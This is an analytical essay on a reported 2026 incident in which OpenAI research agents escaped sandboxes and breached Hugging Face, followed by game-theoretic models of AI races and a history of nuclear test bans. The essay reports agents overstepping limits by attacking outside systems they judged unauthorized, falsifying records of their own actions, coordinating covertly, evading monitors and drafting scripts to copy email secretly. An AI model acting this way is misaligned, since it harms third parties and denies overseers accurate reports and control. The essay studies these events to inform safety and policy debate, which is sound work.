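Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said the agents were looking for answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, but the agents already had the flags. They were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

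OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This fits Omohundro's argument that a machine with a modest goal will seek whatever helps it reach that goal.

The agents did not show the drive to survive that Omohundro also predicted. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes how agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs, hoping to learn something about the scorer. The agent that started the message board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. But if agents can hand over their work, switching one off does not stop the project, and a group can persist even if none of its members tries to survive.

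Some agents continued the attack despite doubting that OpenAI allowed it. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second hesitated because OpenAI had asked it to attack a test program, not a real company, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Copies of the same model could therefore reach opposite decisions, which makes it hard to predict from a few well-behaved runs how thousands will behave.

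Greenblatt writes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the scorer would read those records. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small tests that were easy to notice. Falsified records would have misled a reader in the same way as the scorer, whatever the agents intended.

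OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. Training can also reinforce unwanted behaviour when people rate answers they can't judge. OpenAI believes the secret communication came from deliberately training agents to work in teams.

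The evidence about motives is unusually detailed but has limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove confidential information, though they write that they disclosed any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to AI models. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material, about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their findings also depend heavily on what the agents under investigation wrote while reasoning, which is good evidence of what a model is doing but not a complete record of why.

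### How far the tests were to blame

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused the shared software service to fail. OpenAI's security team repaired the service, which erased an earlier message board that the people in charge of the repair did not know existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

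OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That claim needs some caution, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

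Anthropic's cases also involved faulty tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

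More cases at OpenAI came to light after the summer. Agents had used an old wiki to communicate and had attacked a software repository (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

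A misconfigured test explains how an agent could reach an outside system, but not why it attacked one. The number of cases also makes it hard to blame the misconfigurations on bad luck. If companies with large security teams repeatedly make such mistakes, any plan to confine AI agents has to allow for them.

### What people could still do

Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could stop the agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it began ending the test runs on 19 July and shut down the service that ran the virtual computers used in training on 20 July. It also locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to resist being stopped. But much of the activity had died down before OpenAI acted. Many of the agents' runs had ended early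 on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 logged actions. It had trouble getting help from commercial AI models because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It instead used GLM 5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download and run.

The companies then slowed their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's measures over the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a further pause in September. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

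| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From late July, with runs resuming one by one as OpenAI secured them |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
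| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments | Several weeks |

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations. None of these measures stopped all development. OpenAI wrote in September that its summer pause "did not halt all research". The company also promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough.

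The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its sandboxes. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the improved sandboxes. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and they again found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and barred internet access before training resumed. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

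Outside evidence on the monitors is less favourable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a review earlier in 2026, they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this.

In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI therefore withheld the model because of the same behaviour that had led to the attack. A company that can decline to release a model still has control over it in an important sense.

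The restraint lasted less than two months. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI rates the new model's cyber abilities as critical, its highest risk level. It is also the company's first public model with a high rating for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

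A day after the release, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

### A takeover attempt without the ambition

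Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the most alarming interpretation in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's safety committee, but he was speaking for himself. Christiano defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years.

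80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published the lectures with a summary. According to the summary, the Hugging Face attack followed "almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". The agents organised in secret, divided the work among themselves, broke into other systems for resources and finally took control of some of the computers they were running on. The two main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

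But these agents lacked most of what would make a takeover dangerous. An agent that saw people as obstacles would hide from them and prepare for their response, whereas these agents mostly paid attention to a scorer. Christiano's argument depends on later systems acquiring the missing behaviors, and he thinks training would produce them. In his account, companies reward models for high scores, so the models learn to seek high scores and cheat to get them, and penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. People who catch cheating would then be obstacles to a high score. This is plausible, but the July agents are evidence only for the early steps.

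Christiano's forecasts are easy to confuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for 2027. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That figure is not the chance that it would do so. Christiano also says that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the chance of a takeover about 50%. He stresses that all these numbers are personal judgements, unsupported by any model or past record.

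Others who know the evidence well share some of his alarm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Stuart Russell said at a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure.

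Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue that people should treat AI as a normal technology, see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They write that methods companies already had would have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI did not use them. They add that the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". In their view, abilities grow gradually enough for people to notice failures and respond before anything worse happens. They would hold companies liable for what their agents do, and they expect spending on controlling agents to achieve more than spending on aligning them.

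They write that methods for controlling agents will have to improve as the agents do, and they do not claim that the problem is solved. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This concession matters because known safeguards don't work if companies leave them switched off.

The two sides agree on most of the facts about July but disagree about how failures will change as machines improve. Kapoor and Narayanan expect warnings to keep arriving in time. Christiano doubts they will, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. In excerpts published in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that companies' methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. The eleven days in July support him on this point, but they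 also support Kapoor and Narayanan, since OpenAI had the means to notice sooner.

### From these agents to a superintelligence

A machine far more capable than these agents would presumably have escaped from the same sandboxes. That does not show that better confinement must fail, because OpenAI was not using its monitors and had given the agents a shared service to exploit. The tests during the September pause are more informative, because agents found new ways out of sandboxes that OpenAI had strengthened to hold them. OpenAI closed those routes, but it can't know what a stronger agent would find. Designers therefore have reason to assume that some agents will escape and to rely on a second safeguard that detects them.

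People eventually detected the agents and shut them down in July, but largely because of the agents' weaknesses. The agents overloaded a service their work depended on, wrote out their plans in readable language, misjudged the scorer and got in one another's way. A superintelligence might do none of these things and might act much faster. Vinge's imagined prisoner shows how much planning could then fit into an eleven-day delay. The July shutdown is therefore weak evidence that people could stop a superintelligence.

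The case is even weaker evidence of what such a machine would want. It shows that training can produce agents that seek access and control to raise a test score, and the refusals show that the same training can leave some restraint. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, but the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such training was still not reliable in September. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution while improving themselves. His hope is close to Good's hope for a docile machine.

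Better safeguards also take computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that its security work has delayed its research. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and methods from being stolen. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and an American company that saw its models going wrong could no longer slow down.

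## A model of a race in which caution costs speed

Monitoring, testing and better security take time, and a developer who spends that time may lose to one who doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off, in which several teams compete to make the first powerful AI. In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, but competition can push every team into taking risks. The model can't show whether the teams could agree to stop, because it doesn't include the option of leaving the race, which later models add.

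### Skill, safety and enmity

The race has four rules:

1. Chance gives each of the n teams a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

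A less capable team can therefore win by taking more risk. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1. A rival with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3 scores 0.2, so it wins, and then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival builds a safe AI, a team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

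The maximum capability, µ, determines how much differences in capability matter relative to precautions. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. When µ is much larger, dropping precautions helps a team little by comparison.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also runs an extra risk ε of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

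s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither gains from the risk, since each would also win half the time if both were completely safe. But if one team chose complete safety, the other could win more often by taking a risk.

### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

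With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When the teams know nothing about capabilities, a team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it less often suffers the consequences of its lack of caution, but cutting safety improves its chances of winning just as much as in a smaller race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

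More teams can lower the risk, however, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and enmity is full, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only teams that know they are weak take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Lower enmity reduces the risk because a team loses less when a rival succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A merger also reduces the number of teams.

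Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that discovers it is weak knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. When every capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To catch up, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Losing to the leader is worth s(1 − e). The second team stops trying to catch up when these are equal, which gives:

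s = Δ / e

Close races are the most dangerous in this model. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6. A leader only 0.1 ahead lowers its safety to 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that any team can make its system completely safe by working more slowly, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence completely safe at any speed. In the model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success, although a real disaster might kill everyone. Each team also chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rivals do.

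### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each improves its technology at the same speed until it stops for good, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. At some point, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If either firm stops at that point, the other sees it and stops too. Each firm can predict this, so neither needs to go further for fear of being left behind.

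This works only if each firm notices quickly when its rival has stopped. Otherwise, both may keep going until disaster. They also race to disaster if each has too little trust that the other is rational. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse before it makes them better, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

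Knowing that a rival has stopped therefore reduces danger in this model, whereas knowing how capable a rival is increases danger in the earlier one. But keeping capabilities secret could also undermine restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both firms to race. If the risk is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. Between those levels, either can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

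In that model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Firms that also cared about harm to other people would find restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a state that loses a race may fear domination by the winner as well as lost income.

### A ban between two states

People who think a ban is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view and rejects it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most human intellectual work.) *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each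 side prefers to stop if the other will, but to build if it won't.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states are deciding whether to build a superintelligence. If both stop, each gets 0. If one builds it safely, that state gets 10 and the other gets −40. If there is a disaster, each gets −100.

If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, but haste creates a 20 per cent risk of disaster. A race without disaster is worth an average of −15 to each state, so racing is worth:

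0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × (−100) = −32

A state that builds alone can be more careful. If its risk of disaster is 2 per cent, building is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The state that stays out gets 0.98 × (−40) − 0.02 × 100 = −41.2. The table also gives the results for a risk of 12 per cent.

| Risk when one state builds alone | A state's choice | Its payoff if the other stops | Its payoff if the other builds |
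|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stop | 0 | −41.2 |
| 2% | Build | 7.8 | −32 |
| 12% | Stop | 0 | −47.2 |
| 12% | Build | −3.2 | −32 |

At 2 per cent, building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states build and get −32, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped.

At 12 per cent, the model is an assurance game. A state that expects its rival to stop prefers to stop too, since 0 is better than −3.2. If it expects its rival to build, it prefers to race, since −32 is better than −47.2. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling.

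A state can't be certain what its rival will do. Let q be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping is then worth −47.2(1 − q), and building is worth −3.2q − 32(1 − q). Stopping is better when:

3.2q > 15.2(1 − q)

q > 15.2 / 18.4 ≈ 0.83

Each state therefore has to be about 83 per cent confident that the other will stop. The threshold is so high because a state that stops when its rival doesn't loses 15.2 compared with racing, while a state that builds when its rival has stopped loses only 3.2 compared with stopping.

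The required confidence falls as the risk of building alone rises:

| Risk when one state builds alone | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 2% | No level is enough |
| 10% | 93% |
| 12% | 83% |
| 20% | 63% |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when building alone is worth nothing, which happens at a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same kind of threshold and points out that it doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. That is also true here, but how bad losing would be does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will stop before it stops too. If the penalty for losing were 20 instead of 40, a state facing a 12 per cent risk would need to be only 64 per cent confident.

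Verification can make a state more confident that its rival has stopped. When the risk is 2 per cent, that confidence alone doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival had stopped would still build. But verification can also deter cheating if the rival would detect it in time to catch up. The cheater would then end up in a race worth −32 instead of building alone for 7.8. If d is the chance of detection in time, cheating is worth 7.8(1 − d) − 32d, which is negative once d exceeds about 20 per cent. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors don't have to catch every violation, as long as they catch enough of them early enough for the victim to respond.

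Whether a ban can hold depends on what leaders believe about the risk and on how good verification is. If nobody can detect violations in time and leaders think the machine is fairly safe, McGinnis and Vinge may be right that a ban would fail. If leaders think the machine is dangerous, each has a reason to keep the ban but still needs good evidence that the other is keeping it.

More detailed models support this conclusion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that countries in its model tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation is more stable. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that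 cooperation could become possible when the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead of the other and assumes a 15 per cent risk of disaster if a state that races wins. Its formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, can sustain a mutual pause if each thinks a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Each would pause regardless of what its rival did only if it thought a disaster would be about 8.9 times as bad.

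When one state is far ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it by taking fewer precautions. A ban that suits the leader may therefore need to offer its rival an extra incentive to agree.

These results call for some caution because the paper has not been peer reviewed and two of its co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's formulas, a state still wins with a safe superintelligence after both states have paused, so the model describes a race slowed for safety rather than a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence.

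### Whether higher stakes help

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined the claim that regulation of superhuman AI would fail because governments compete. Critics pointed to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which they said had failed. Shulman discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and in 2011 he and Armstrong argued that these differences give states more to gain from controlling AI.

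Shulman and Armstrong point out that states can tolerate a new nuclear power, because deterrence has been stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, could endanger every state, either through an accident or by giving one state overwhelming military power. A lead of a few months could put the winner many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. States would therefore gain more from an agreement that prevented this than from a nuclear treaty.

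In the example above, if the harm from a disaster is 200 instead of 100, the confidence a state needs at a 12 per cent risk falls from 83 to 32 per cent. If the harm from losing the race is 80 instead of 40, it rises from 83 to 91 per cent. An intelligence explosion could make both outcomes worse, which would favour a ban if leaders mainly fear an accident but make it more fragile if they mainly fear losing to their rival.

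Shulman and Armstrong, like McGinnis, expected an AI agreement to be harder to verify than a nuclear one. They also expected it to be harder to enforce, because a state can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, but a secret intelligence explosion might make the violator too strong to punish by the time anyone discovered it. They hoped that early AI systems would make enforcement easier, or give some powers enough of an advantage to impose safety rules on everyone else.

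There is little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global disaster. The scientists who built the atomic bomb considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, so leaders never had to decide whether to build the bomb despite a serious risk of that kind.

### When leaders disagree about the risk

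In the example, both states believe the same numbers, though real leaders may disagree widely about them. Abraham and colleagues also assume shared beliefs, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences of belief to later work.

Suppose one state thinks building alone carries a 12 per cent risk and the other thinks it carries 2 per cent. Without a credible threat of timely detection, the optimistic state will build regardless of what its rival does. If the cautious state knows this, it will race too, since it prefers a payoff of −32 from racing to −47.2 from holding back. The optimistic state can therefore start a race even if its estimate is wrong. Shulman and Armstrong add that the powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

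Leaders seem likely to disagree about the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". None of the three decides policy for a state, and their figures don't measure the risk when only one state builds. But differences of this size could put two leaders on opposite sides of the 9 per cent threshold.

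Inspectors can't verify what a leader believes. A government that wanted its rival to stop would have a reason to exaggerate its own fears, so its statements would be weak evidence. Evidence about the machines, such as tests that both governments trust, would be more useful because it could change both estimates. Abraham and colleagues likewise expect countries to keep having an incentive to speed up until they find ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

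### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI companies already describe their situation as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

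A month later, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause. Its earlier policy had committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

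Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitments were binding.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models in two situations:

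- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

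This leaves out the case in which a careless rival is close behind, which is when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the greatest risks. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case, though it can still choose to, and it suspended some of its training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

The change shows how competition can weaken a company's promise, but it doesn't show that keeping the promise would have done harm. Anthropic makes money by continuing, so it has an interest in believing that pausing alone would achieve nothing. It also assumes that rivals would carry on, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that sees its rival stop may stop as well. Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on what it can find out about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether those commitments apply.

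## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: two bans between military rivals

Since the first nuclear weapons, governments have had the same trouble finding out what their rivals are doing. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would manage every plant able to produce material for bombs and inspect peaceful research. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The United States would start giving up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, insisted on keeping its veto and wanted the Americans to disarm before inspections began. Under either plan, one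 side would have had to trust the other during the most dangerous stage. The Soviet Union refused to support Baruch's plan when the commission voted in December, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The two rivals later agreed to ban nuclear tests above ground, and then to ban biological weapons. If the argument against prohibition is right, a state that obeyed such a ban should have fallen behind. The biological weapons ban directly tests this, because one superpower obeyed it while the other cheated for about twenty years.

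### What instruments could detect from abroad

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. An American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests against fallout spread around the world. President Kennedy also wanted a ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and a country that can't test a weapon finds it harder to develop one.

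In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect each other's tests. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, and sends out a pressure wave and a radio pulse. When a bomb explodes deep underground, the rock traps most of the debris, and a distant station records only a tremor, which may look like a small earthquake. The experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

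The three powers stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban. New American data then suggested that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this conclusion was wrong, but it held up the talks.

Critics of a ban also looked for ways a country could cheat. A bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity produces a much weaker tremor. Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that this effect was real but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents assumed the digging would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide. Some objections were less serious. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled military officers warning that the Soviet Union might test bombs behind the moon (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test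 Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2003).

### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors would have to visit the site of a tremor to settle whether it had been a nuclear test. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in reply to an American suggestion of 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, again offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator had already mentioned two to four. President Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the negotiator had said eight to ten. By April 1963 the West was asking for seven, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department,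 *Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963).

According to Burr and Montford, the American figure of 20 came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose that inspectors pick tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. If ten of the 100 tremors were secret tests, three inspections would miss all of them with probability:

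(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) ≈ 0.73

They would therefore catch at least one 27 per cent of the time. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors. A state developing a new weapon also usually needs more than one test. In the invented example of two states deciding whether to build a superintelligence, a 20 per cent chance of timely detection deterred cheating. Three inspections might therefore have deterred a long series of tests, though not an isolated test.

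The acceptable level of risk was a political question, and Daley says that neither government got its number of inspections from a technical expert. McNamara thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, whose consent any treaty needed, wanted a system that nobody could evade. Khrushchev worried about what inspectors might see on the way to a site, and wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also wanted to agree on the number of inspections before agreeing on how they would work, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted the reverse order.

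### Banning only what they could check

In September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspections. The Soviet Union had just ended the three-year pause with a series of atmospheric tests, and it refused. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more eager to reduce tension, and on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the idea because it avoided the question of inspectors. When talks began in Moscow two weeks later, he ruled out even one inspection. The negotiators agreed on a text in ten days.

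The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. The American military accepted the treaty in return for a large programme of underground tests, more money for the weapons laboratories and better monitoring of Soviet activity. The United States also stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union cheated.

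Underground testing then continued for three more decades. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because the fallout that had alarmed people was mostly gone. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

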